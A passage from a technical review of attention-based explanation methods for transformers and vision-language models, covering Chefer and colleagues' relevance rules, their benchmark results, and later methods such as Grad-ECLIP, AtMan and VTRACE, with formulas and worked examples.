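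Propagating relevance through a sum conserves the total but can produce very large values. For $u + v$, the rule gives $u$ the share $u/(u+v)$ and $v$ the share $v/(u+v)$. If $u = 100$, $v = -99$ and the incoming relevance is 1, then $u$ receives 100 and $v$ receives −99. These add up to 1, but each is about a hundred times the incoming relevance in magnitude. Residual connections regularly add positive and negative numbers, so such near-cancellations can occur in any block, and the next block may enlarge the values further.

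Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalisation:

$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{\left|\sum R^u\right|}{\left|\sum R^u\right| + \left|\sum R^v\right|} \cdot \frac{\sum R}{\sum R^u}$$

The formula for $v$ is the same with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. The first fraction sets each side's share of the incoming total, in proportion to the absolute value of its total relevance. The second rescales that side's values so that they add up to its share. In the example, $u$ receives $100 \times \frac{100}{199} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 0.503$ and $v$ receives $-99 \times \frac{99}{199} \times \frac{1}{-99} \approx 0.497$. For a matrix product, the two sides have equal totals before the correction, so each gets half of the incoming relevance and the total is no longer doubled.

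This loses some information about signs. In the example, $v$ almost cancelled $u$, yet it ends up with a positive relevance nearly as large as $u$'s. Whenever a branch's total relevance is negative, all the signs inside it flip, so its total becomes positive.

Chefer and colleagues prove that the normalised total for each side lies between zero and the incoming total, but this does not limit single entries. Let $u = (100, -99)$, $v = (-99, 100)$ and $R = (1, 1)$. Before normalisation, the relevances are (100, −99) and (−99, 100), so each side has a total of 1, half of the incoming 2. The formula therefore leaves the entries unchanged, at about a hundred times the magnitude of those in $R$. Conserving relevance in transformers remained an open problem, and later papers proposed other rules.

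### Multiplying relevance by the gradient

Transformer attribution does not pass relevance all the way to the pixels. It reads off the relevance of the attention weights in each block $b$, a matrix $R^{(b)}$ for every head, and multiplies each entry by the gradient of the class score with respect to the same attention weight. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection:

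$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big]$$

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all the blocks, as rollout does with its averaged attention matrices, and turns the [CLS] row of the product into a heatmap.

The gradient makes the map class-specific. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and a block has two heads. In the [CLS] row, the first head has a relevance of 0.3 on the cat's patch and 0.1 on the dog's, and the second head has 0.1 on the cat's and 0.3 on the dog's. Assume these values are the same for both classes, which is nearly true in practice. The gradient of the "cat" score is 2 for attention to the cat and −1 for attention to the dog. The gradient of the "dog" score is −1 for attention to the cat and 2 for attention to the dog.

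| | Cat's patch, map for "cat" | Dog's patch, map for "cat" | Cat's patch, map for "dog" | Dog's patch, map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.1 × −1, set to 0 | 0.3 × −1, set to 0 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Second head | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.3 × −1, set to 0 | 0.1 × −1, set to 0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Averaging the relevance alone would have given each patch 0.2 in both maps. The method uses gradients much as Grad-CAM does, but it works on attention weights instead of feature maps, uses a separate gradient for each weight, and covers every block.

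The finished map ranks patches, but its values are no longer shares of the class score. Normalisation keeps the total relevance at 1 as relevance propagates back through the layers, but multiplying by gradients and deleting negative products changes that total by an unpredictable amount. Conservation therefore only keeps the intermediate values reasonable. Deleting the negative products also removes all evidence against the class.

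The role of the identity matrix changes too. In rollout, attention and the residual connection count equally. Here the identity has a weight of 1, while the relevance-gradient products do not have to sum to anything in particular. For two blocks with products $E_1$ and $E_2$,

$$(I + E_1)(I + E_2) = I + E_1 + E_2 + E_1E_2$$

If the entries of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are small, the last term is tiny and the result is close to a sum over the blocks. This would keep the map from collapsing as rollout does in deep models, but would give little weight to the indirect paths that rollout was meant to trace.

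### Results on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues openly aim for good benchmark results. They observe that researchers do not agree on what explainability or relevance means, and describe their approach as one that "avoids controversial issues". They argue that methods with a clear theory depend on specific assumptions and often do no better on real data. The case for their rules therefore rests largely on benchmark scores, and so depends on how informative those benchmarks are.

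The table shows the results for ViT-Base in percent. The perturbation columns cover the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using maps for the predicted class. The other three columns cover the 4,276 outlined images. Higher is better in every column except positive perturbation, where lower is better.

| Method | Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
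| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer attribution had the best score in every column. Its lead over raw attention was consistently large, but its lead over rollout was uneven. On positive perturbation, its score was 3 points, or about 15%, lower than rollout's. On negative perturbation, it was ahead by only 1.06 points, or 2%. With 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.2 points, so the difference is probably not chance. But it comes from one model and one way of masking pixels, and it is far too small to suggest that rollout is useless for finding the parts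 of an image that a model doesn't need.

The segmentation results show a similar contrast: the method leads rollout by 6.5 points on mIoU but only 1.3 on mAP. Unlike mAP, mIoU depends on the cutoff at each map's mean, so part of rollout's disadvantage may come from how its scores are distributed around that mean rather than how it ranks the pixels.

LRP with its original rules did very badly, worse than raw attention in all five columns, although it uses far more of the network. Partial LRP, which stops at the last attention layer, gave much better maps than LRP continued to the pixels. These results fit the view that the original rules fail inside a transformer and that errors build up as relevance passes through more layers.

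### Telling two animals apart

Chefer and colleagues ran two tests of whether the maps depend on the class. In the first, they repeated the perturbation tests with maps for the true class instead of the predicted one. Transformer attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 on positive perturbation and from 54.16 to 55.04 on negative. Grad-CAM also improved, by half a point on each. LRP and partial LRP changed by no more than 0.01, so they are class-agnostic in practice on a ViT, much as Sixt and colleagues had found on convolutional networks.

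The improvement of about one point comes entirely from images that the model misclassifies, because the maps for the predicted class and the true class are identical for all other images. When the model is wrong, masking the evidence for its answer can make it switch to the right one, which raises accuracy when masking should lower it. Using the map for the true class avoids this problem.

The second comparison used photographs with two kinds of animal, such as a dog and a cat or an elephant and a zebra. Rollout, raw attention, LRP and partial LRP gave similar maps for both animals. Grad-CAM gave different maps, but they did not match the animals well. Transformer attribution highlighted the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat". This is the paper's most persuasive demonstration, because a class-agnostic method could not pass it. It is also the least systematic, because Chefer and colleagues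 show a selection of examples, with more in the appendix, but did not measure how often the method picks the right animal across a large set of such images.

Combining plain attention weights with only the gradient, as Chefer and colleagues did in their next paper, also gave better scores for the true class than for the predicted class, and that difference can only come from the gradient.

### The test on film reviews

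The method also works on text. Chefer and colleagues trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared its heatmaps with passages that people had marked as supporting the correct label. For each of 200 test reviews, they took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens and computed an F1 score for their overlap with the marked passages. Transformer attribution scored higher than all the other methods at every number of tokens, though no method scored above roughly 0.25.

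This test measures agreement with people and gives little evidence of what BERT relied on. Chefer and colleagues point out that it favours maps that ignore the class. The annotators marked whole sentences, which often contain both positive and negative words. Partial LRP highlights both kinds, which gives it an advantage over a map that separates them. Transformer attribution still scored higher, which is evidence in its favour, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret.

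The example maps are more informative than the scores. When Chefer and colleagues generated maps for both the positive and negative labels, only their method highlighted suitable words for each. BERT had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite labels. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted negative words as evidence for a positive review. Rollout put most of its weight on [SEP], as expected from that token's high attention weights and short value vectors.

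### Where the improvement comes from

Chefer and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their method. The table adds two of the baselines, because they use the same last block.

| Scores in each attention matrix | Blocks used | Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (raw attention) | Last | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Relevance (partial LRP) | Last | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
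| Relevance × gradient | Last | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Relevance × gradient | Second | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
| Relevance × attention weights | All | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Relevance × gradient (full method) | All | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Using relevance and gradients in the last block alone gives 80 to 87% of the full method's improvement over raw attention, depending on the measure. This beats rollout, which uses all 12 blocks, on positive perturbation and mIoU, but not on negative perturbation. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage comes mainly from combining relevance with gradients. Multiplying across the blocks adds about 1 point on positive perturbation and about 2 points each on negative perturbation and mIoU.

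Using the second block alone does worse than using raw attention from the last block. This is expected, because the second block's [CLS] row shows only what [CLS] takes directly from the patches at that stage. Much of the information that decides the answer is still in the patch vectors and reaches [CLS] later.

Replacing the gradients with attention weights makes every score worse. The negative perturbation score drops to 52.88, just below rollout's 53.10, so the method loses its narrow lead on that test without the gradients. The table omits the opposite change, which would keep the gradients and replace relevance with attention weights. When Chefer and colleagues tried this in their next paper, the results on ViT-Base hardly changed, which suggested that the LRP step could be dropped.

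## Explaining models that combine images and text

Rollout and Transformer attribution both multiply square matrices, one per layer, whose rows and columns stand for the same tokens. Co-attention also produces matrices whose rows and columns stand for different tokens. For a question of 10 word pieces and an image of 36 regions, LXMERT produces 10 × 10 matrices for attention among words, 36 × 36 matrices for attention among regions, and 10 × 36 and 36 × 10 matrices for attention between the two. One cannot add an identity matrix to a 10 × 36 matrix. Multiplying only the language stream's 10 × 10 matrices would score the words but give no heatmap for the image, because the product has no column for any region.

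In a 2021 follow-up, Chefer and colleagues proposed generic attention explainability, a method that works for all these kinds of attention. It also drops LRP, the most laborious part of Transformer attribution.

### Four relevance matrices

The method keeps four matrices, $R^{tt}$, $R^{ii}$, $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$, where $t$ stands for text and $i$ for image. The first letter gives the tokens whose vectors are being explained, and the second gives the input tokens that contribute to those vectors. For example, row 1 of $R^{ti}$ contains the relevance of every image region to the first text token.

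Before any attention, each token contains only itself. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ therefore start as identity matrices, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start as zeros. The calculation then follows the attention layers in the order in which the model runs them. Each layer first has to be reduced to a single matrix:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

This is the formula from Transformer attribution with attention weights in place of LRP relevance.

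When words attend to words, two of the matrices change:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ti}$$

The second update is necessary because a word may already contain visual information. If [CLS] attends to "dog" after "dog" has attended to part of the image, [CLS] also receives some information from that part. The image stream uses the same two rules with the letters swapped.

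When a model uses self-attention alone, only the first rule applies, and it amounts to multiplying the matrices $I + \bar A$ of all the layers. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) therefore describes the method as rollout with gradient-weighted heads.

### A co-attention update

Gradients tend to be small, so the values that self-attention adds to $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ are usually tiny compared with the ones on the diagonal. Before using these matrices in a co-attention layer, the method rescales them. It subtracts the identity, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back:

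$$\hat R = R - I, \qquad \bar R_{mn} = \frac{\hat R_{mn}}{\sum_k \hat R_{mk}} + I_{mn}$$

Suppose the image matrix has the rows (1.02, 0.02) and (0, 1.05). Subtracting the identity leaves (0.02, 0.02) and (0, 0.05). Dividing each row by its sum gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and adding the identity back gives the normalised rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). Each row now sums to 2, with 1 from the identity, which represents the token itself, and 1 from what self-attention has mixed in. This reintroduces rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally, but only for this step.

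When words attend to regions, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^\top \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{it}$$

Take a single text token that attends to the two regions with gradient-weighted values of 0.3 and 0.1. With only one text token, the normalised text matrix is just the number 2. The update to $R^{ti}$ is then

$$2 \times (0.3,\ 0.1)\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = 2 \times (0.45,\ 0.35) = (0.9,\ 0.7)$$

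The first region's attention value is three times the second's, but the two regions are almost equal in the result because the first region's vector already contained information from the second. Without normalisation, the product of the attention values and the image matrix would be about (0.31, 0.11), and the mixing between regions would have little effect. If [CLS] later attends to this token with a value of 0.2, the self-attention rule adds (0.18, 0.14) to the row for [CLS].

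The update to $R^{tt}$ accounts for information that has passed from the words to the image and back. It adds nothing at the first co-attention layer because $R^{it}$ is still zero there.

The transposed text factor is hard to justify as a way of tracing information. When the text has several words, this factor adds the image regions that one word attends to to that word's row and to the row of every word it drew on earlier. But at this step the visual information reaches only the word that attends to it, and the self-attention rule already accounts for any that reaches other words later. The simpler update $R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ii}$ would follow the information directly, but Chefer and colleagues did not test it.

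### Which rules each model needs

VisualBERT puts words and image regions in one sequence, so it needs only one matrix and one rule. LXMERT needs all four matrices and all the rules. DETR needs three matrices, because its decoder draws on the encoded image but nothing flows back to the encoder. In the table, $e$ stands for the encoder's image cells and $d$ for the decoder's object queries.

| | VisualBERT | LXMERT | DETR |
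|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | One for all tokens | $R^{tt}, R^{ii}, R^{ti}, R^{it}$ | $R^{ee}, R^{dd}, R^{de}$ |
| Self-attention rules | First only | Both, in each stream | First in the encoder, both in the decoder |
| Co-attention rules | None | Both, in each direction | Only the update to $R^{de}$ |
| Explanation | [CLS] row | [CLS] rows of $R^{tt}$ (words) and $R^{ti}$ (regions) | Row $j$ of $R^{de}$ for detection $j$ |

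### Removing words and regions

Chefer and colleagues ran the perturbation tests separately for image tokens and text tokens on their 10,000 visual question answering examples. The table gives LXMERT's area under the accuracy curve, in percent. Higher is better for negative perturbation, and lower is better for positive perturbation.

| Method | Image, negative | Image, positive | Text, negative | Text, positive |
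|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Generic attention explainability | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |

Accuracy never reaches zero because the other input stays intact. A model that can read "What colour is the banana?" will often answer correctly without the picture. This guessing narrows the range of the image scores in particular. For the new method, the gap between negative and positive perturbation is 12 points on images and 27 on text, so a lead of one or two points on images means more than it seems to.

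The new method outperforms Transformer attribution by 1.8 and 1.7 points on the two image tests, but by only 0.5 and 0.1 on text. The smaller gap on text is expected, since the words' relevance comes mostly from self-attention, which both methods handle the same way. The image comparison is less fair because Transformer attribution has no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using only the last co-attention layer. The image results show that tracing all the layers works better than this adaptation.

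Rollout did very badly on text. Removing the words it ranked lowest hurt the model more than removing those it ranked highest, so the reverse ranking would have been better.

On VisualBERT, the new method and Transformer attribution performed similarly, though the new method had a clearer advantage when text tokens were removed.

### Object masks from DETR

Chefer and colleagues turned heatmaps for DETR into object masks on COCO's 5,000 validation images. They kept detections with a class probability above 50% and separated foreground from background with Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold automatically from the distribution of values. They then compared the masks with COCO's object outlines, which DETR had not seen in training because it had learned only to draw boxes.

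| | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Partial LRP | Raw attention | Transformer attribution | Generic attention explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (AP) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| AP, large objects | 0.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| Average recall | 0.4 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

These are the largest differences in the paper, but the test was lenient. COCO normally counts a mask as a match only if its intersection-over-union with the outline is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this to 0.2, so a 50-pixel mask matches a 40-pixel outline if they share 15 pixels. They also left out small objects. They report that at stricter thresholds the other methods were barely better than chance and their own was only two to three times better than chance.

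A map that makes a poor mask may also still be a good explanation. DETR's decoder focuses on extremities such as heads and legs, so a map that showed this faithfully would cover little of the animal. The experiment is good evidence that the new rules connect each detection to the right object, but weaker evidence that they find the pixels the detection depended on.

In the paper's ablations, removing row normalisation lowers AP from 13.1 to 11.7, and removing the two self-attention factors from the $R^{ti}$ rule lowers it to 11.5. On LXMERT's images, both changes lower the negative score by about a point but slightly improve the positive one, from 51.10 to 50.60 and 50.57. Accumulating relevance over the layers matters far more. When Chefer and colleagues kept only each layer's new values and discarded the earlier ones, removing the most relevant regions first gave almost the same score as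 removing the least relevant first (60.40 and 60.41), so the map no longer ranked the regions usefully.

### Whether LRP adds anything

For models with only self-attention, the two methods differ only in whether they multiply the gradients by LRP relevance or by plain attention weights. On ViT-Base, each method did better on one perturbation test by less than a point. The method without LRP scored 54.61 on negative perturbation, where higher is better, compared with 54.16 for Transformer attribution. On positive perturbation, where lower is better, it scored 17.32 compared with 17.03. Maps for the true class showed the same pattern, with 55.67 against 55.04 on negative perturbation and 16.72 against 16.04 on positive perturbation.

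Chefer and colleagues also tested the new method on LXMERT with LRP added back. The negative image score dropped from 63.24 to 62.41, the positive image score stayed at 51.10, and the text scores moved by less than half a point. They recommend leaving LRP out because it requires a special version of every layer in the network, while the new method needs only the attention weights and their gradients.

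A derivation by Cui and Fan helps to explain why so little is lost. A head's output at position $m$ is $o_m = \sum_n A_{mn}v_n$, where $v_n$ is the value vector of token $n$. The gradient of the score $y$ with respect to an attention weight is therefore

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{mn}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_m}\cdot v_n$$

The gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight includes the value vector that the weight multiplies, information the weight alone lacks. Multiplying the weight by this gradient gives a linear estimate of how much token $n$ raised the score through this head. A token like [SEP], with a high weight and a short value vector, therefore no longer dominates. To a first approximation, the gradient already supplies the missing information that LRP was supposed to add.

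These results show that the LRP rules in Transformer attribution contributed almost nothing once gradients were included, but a better form of LRP remains possible.

### What else researchers found inside these models

Heatmaps explain one answer at a time. Other researchers in 2020 and 2021 studied how vision-language transformers use images and text in general. In *Behind the Scene* (2020), Cao, Gan and colleagues examined LXMERT and UNITER. UNITER, like VisualBERT, processes words and image regions in one sequence. They mainly used probing, testing whether the attention weights or token vectors contained particular information, sometimes by training a small classifier on them.

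Cao and colleagues first measured how much the text and image inputs blend. For each layer, they sorted the token vectors into two clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the division into words and image regions, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In UNITER, the score fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last, so words and regions became harder to tell apart. In LXMERT's five cross-modal layers, it rose from 0.42 to 0.75 before dropping back to 0.43. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because LXMERT has separate parameters for each stream.

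UNITER's heads also specialised. Only 15% of them were more likely than not to have some image region that put most of its attention on the text. A few heads linked regions to the phrases that described them. For animals, the strongest such head gave the right phrase an average weight of 0.285, compared with 0.139 for a random phrase. These links held on average but were far too weak to identify the right region in a given picture. A classifier that used all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region belonged together was right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

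Cao and colleagues' best-known observation is that UNITER's [CLS] token attends more to text than to the image. They infer that the model relies more on text for its decisions. This inference has the usual weakness of raw attention maps, since the text vectors may already contain visual information by the middle layers.

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tested how models use images and text by changing the inputs. They gave five models, including LXMERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, captioned photographs with either a phrase or an object hidden, and had them predict what was missing. Then they removed information from the other input. Removing the whole image made predictions of hidden words up to 25% worse, while removing the whole caption made predictions of hidden objects only 1 to 10% worse.

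So the word vectors depended heavily on the picture, while the region vectors depended little on the words. This is consistent with the attention measurements, because a model can attend mostly to text and still depend on the image if the text vectors carry the image's information. For the same reason, an explanation method needs to update $R^{ti}$ during self-attention among words. Frank and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels caused the asymmetry, since an object detector had produced the object categories and captions were of little help in predicting its mistakes.

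The experiment by Frank and colleagues also exposes a problem with the perturbation test on LXMERT. The detected regions often overlap, so removing one box can leave much of the object visible in another. To avoid this, they removed every region that covered at least half of the target object. They did so by replacing the regions with an average vector rather than deleting them, to keep the input closer to the models' training data.

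### Applying the method to CLIP

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text and compares their final vectors by cosine similarity. It has no co-attention, so the self-attention rule is enough. The similarity between an image and a caption replaces the class score, so the heatmap depends on the caption.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, compared explanation methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with CLIP choosing among the 1,000 category names. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from each image, or inserted them into an empty one, in 100 steps of 0.5%. They also ran a pointing game on 12,419 images with object outlines, checking whether the heatmap's brightest point lay on the object. All results are percentages.

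| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 38.3 | 24.9 | 12.2 |
| Rollout | 40.8 | 28.0 | 13.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.2 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| Generic attention explainability | 33.6 | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6 | 38.4 | 89.0 |

Generic attention explainability performed much better than rollout, but its brightest point missed the object more than half the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute these misses to CLIP's attention weights, which softmax concentrates on very few patches. The bright background spots that other researchers found in OpenCLIP may also contribute, but this comparison did not test for them.

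The paper's own method uses only the last layer of the image encoder. It multiplies each patch's value vector by the gradient of the similarity with respect to the attention output, then weights the result by a softened version of the attention scores that skips softmax. Including earlier layers made the image heatmaps less faithful. In a small study with ten pictures, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. The heatmaps raised the share of correct guesses from 67.6% to 80.0%. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive, because the reported p-value of 0.032 is for a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

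Cui and Fan raise the serious objection that Grad-ECLIP computes its heatmap on an altered model. It merges the last layer's attention heads into one without retraining, which makes CLIP perform badly. For two matching pairs of pictures and captions, the original similarity scores were 29.1 and 35.1, well above the 16.3 and 14.1 of the mismatched pairs. After the change, the matching pairs scored 17.6 and 17.5, and one of the mismatched pairs scored 22.5. The altered model therefore prefers the wrong caption for one picture, which a clear heatmap of the right object does not explain well.

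Cui and Fan also show that softening can change the order of the patches. With a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the second key originally scores higher, 1.414 to 0.8. Grad-ECLIP scales the vectors to length 1 first, so the first key scores higher, 0.8 to 0.71. Cui and Fan have a stake in this, since reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own attention-based methods with Grad-ECLIP, but the objection holds regardless. The good deletion score shows that the heatmap ranks pixels usefully, but not that it explains how the original CLIP works.

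### Models that write their answers

Newer vision-language models, such as LLaVA, convert the image into tokens, place them in the same sequence as the prompt and generate a reply one token at a time. These models do not produce a single class score to explain. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the explanation may instead target a token's probability, a whole sentence or a corrected answer.

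*LVLM-Interpret* (2024) adapts Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps to large vision-language models by passing relevance back through the language model and the vision transformer, producing a separate map for each generated token. *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) follows this approach and gives the formula, which is the self-attention rule with the gradient of one output token. This formula does not set negative products to zero, so evidence for and against a token can cancel out.

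The user then has to decide which of the many maps to look at. *H-POPE* (2024) studies hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture. It averages only the maps for "yes", "no" and the object or attribute in the question. This is reasonable for short answers, but it offers little guidance for a paragraph of free text.

Memory became a more immediate obstacle, because computing gradients requires storing intermediate results for the whole network. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, found that Chefer and colleagues' method (they cite the paper on Transformer attribution) needed more than twice the memory of running the model. Even with optimisations, the method could not run on a model of 34 billion parameters within 80 gigabytes. *FastRM* (2024) trains a small add-on module to predict the relevance maps. This avoids computing gradients, but users then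 have to consider the module's errors as well.

AtMan, a method by Deiseroth and colleagues, doesn't use gradients. It suppresses one input token at a time by multiplying all its pre-softmax attention scores by 0.1 in every layer and head, then measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. In the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" had by far the largest effect on the prediction "fries". For images, AtMan also suppresses patches whose vectors are similar to that of the chosen patch, because an object usually covers several patches and the model can recover from losing one.

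Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 suppresses the token only if the score is positive. A negative score moves closer to zero, which raises the token's attention weight. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried subtracting from the scores, which they found more natural in principle, but it worked less well when combined with the suppression of similar patches.

They tested the methods on 27,871 photographs with MAGMA, a generative model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the maps with object outlines. Precision is the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the outline. Recall is the average relevance inside the outline, relative to the map's highest value.

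| | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Chefer and colleagues | AtMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 43.6 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Recall | 1.3 | Not compared here | 11.7 | 15.7 |

The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a uniform map would score about 56 on precision and 100 on recall. By this standard, the gradient method is barely informative and rollout is worse than a uniform map. Rollout put most of its relevance on the last two image patches, whatever the picture showed. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the causal mask is responsible. It lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last patches can draw on nearly the whole image. Removing the final patch from the map improved the scores, but it also removed any explanation of that patch.

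AtMan clearly does better on this test, though part of its advantage may be specific to MAGMA, whose added adapter layers could interfere with gradient methods. On BLIP, a model with a separate image encoder, the gap in precision was smaller, at 64.6 against 59.7. On questions about written passages, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.7 and 72.7. AtMan also uses less memory but is slower, taking roughly ten times as long to explain an image because it needs one run of the model per token.

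### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed work on explaining multimodal models from January 2020 to January 2024. They found that attention was still the most common basis for explanations, and concluded that these methods often miss interactions between the inputs and that researchers rarely evaluate them systematically.

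More recent work tends to look for a direct link between image patches and the generated words. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) ranks patches by how much they increase the log-probability of the answer and shows the result next to the average attention. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) uses Token Activation Map, which projects the final vectors of the image tokens onto the model's vocabulary. If no patch has a high value for "car" when the model writes "car", the word probably came from language patterns the model learned rather than from the picture.

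Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a further problem, because the image can influence the answer through the written reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution to the answer, 51st by the single strongest path through the reasoning, and 2nd by the sum of all the paths.

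Their method, VTRACE, first measures how strongly each token contributes to each later one. For this it uses attention weights and value vectors, after subtracting the average value vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, as the case may be. If $\hat W$ is the matrix of these contributions, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1, the sum over all direct and indirect paths is

$$R = \gamma\hat W + \gamma^2\hat W^2 + \gamma^3\hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

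where $\gamma$ controls the weight of longer paths. The series ends after finitely many terms because tokens can only influence later ones. Rollout multiplies matrices from different layers, whereas VTRACE averages over the layers first and follows paths along the text.

VTRACE then corrects the balance between image and text, since Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods rank punctuation and answer letters above the relevant patches. It hides the image and the prompt, first separately and then together, and uses Shapley values to divide the combined effect between them. If hiding the image lowers the log-probability of the response by 2, hiding the prompt lowers it by 5, and hiding both lowers it by 6, the image's share is ½(2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and the prompt's is 4.5. VTRACE would then rescale the image scores so that their total is a third of the text scores' total. Because there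 are only two inputs to compare, computing exact Shapley values takes a few runs of the model.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, one of six collections of visual reasoning questions. AttnLRP is a newer form of LRP designed for attention, and FlashTrace follows contributions through a limited number of reasoning steps.

| Method | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
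|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE was best on all six collections, and with about 3,000 tokens it needed 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP. Most of the gain comes from the indirect paths. Without them, the average insertion score for image and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Leaving out the correction between image and text lowered it only to 0.602, though the correction may still matter to someone reading the top of the ranking. Generic attention explainability was not among the seven baselines, so how it compares on these models is still unknown.

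The scoring has a limitation similar to that of the LXMERT test. Yuan and colleagues remove tokens from the input but keep the model's original response, then measure how likely each response token is given the ones before it. If the response has already mentioned the officer's cap, the model can use that mention to predict later tokens even after the patch is removed. The test therefore measures support for the response as written, and could underestimate how much the image mattered when the model first generated it.

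A stricter check would hide the evidence and have the model answer again. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* moves toward this by searching for a small set of image areas that passes tests of the model's behaviour. Computation is again the difficulty, since every candidate set may require another run of the image encoder and the language model.

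## Later rules for conserving relevance

Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP in their second paper because it was laborious and added little once they used gradients. Other researchers kept LRP and changed its rules. The first major revision aimed to restore conservation of relevance. Lior Wolf, a co-author of both Chefer papers, worked on it with Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, two of the original developers of LRP.

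### Where relevance gets lost

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from a simple method called gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the class score $f$:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The same product can be computed for the units of any hidden layer, so one can check whether the total changes between layers. A linear layer without a bias preserves the total, and there the method gives the same result as the basic LRP rule. Ali and colleagues proved that two parts of a transformer change the total.

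One is layer normalisation. If the values entering it have variance $\text{Var}$, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\text{Var}+\epsilon}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

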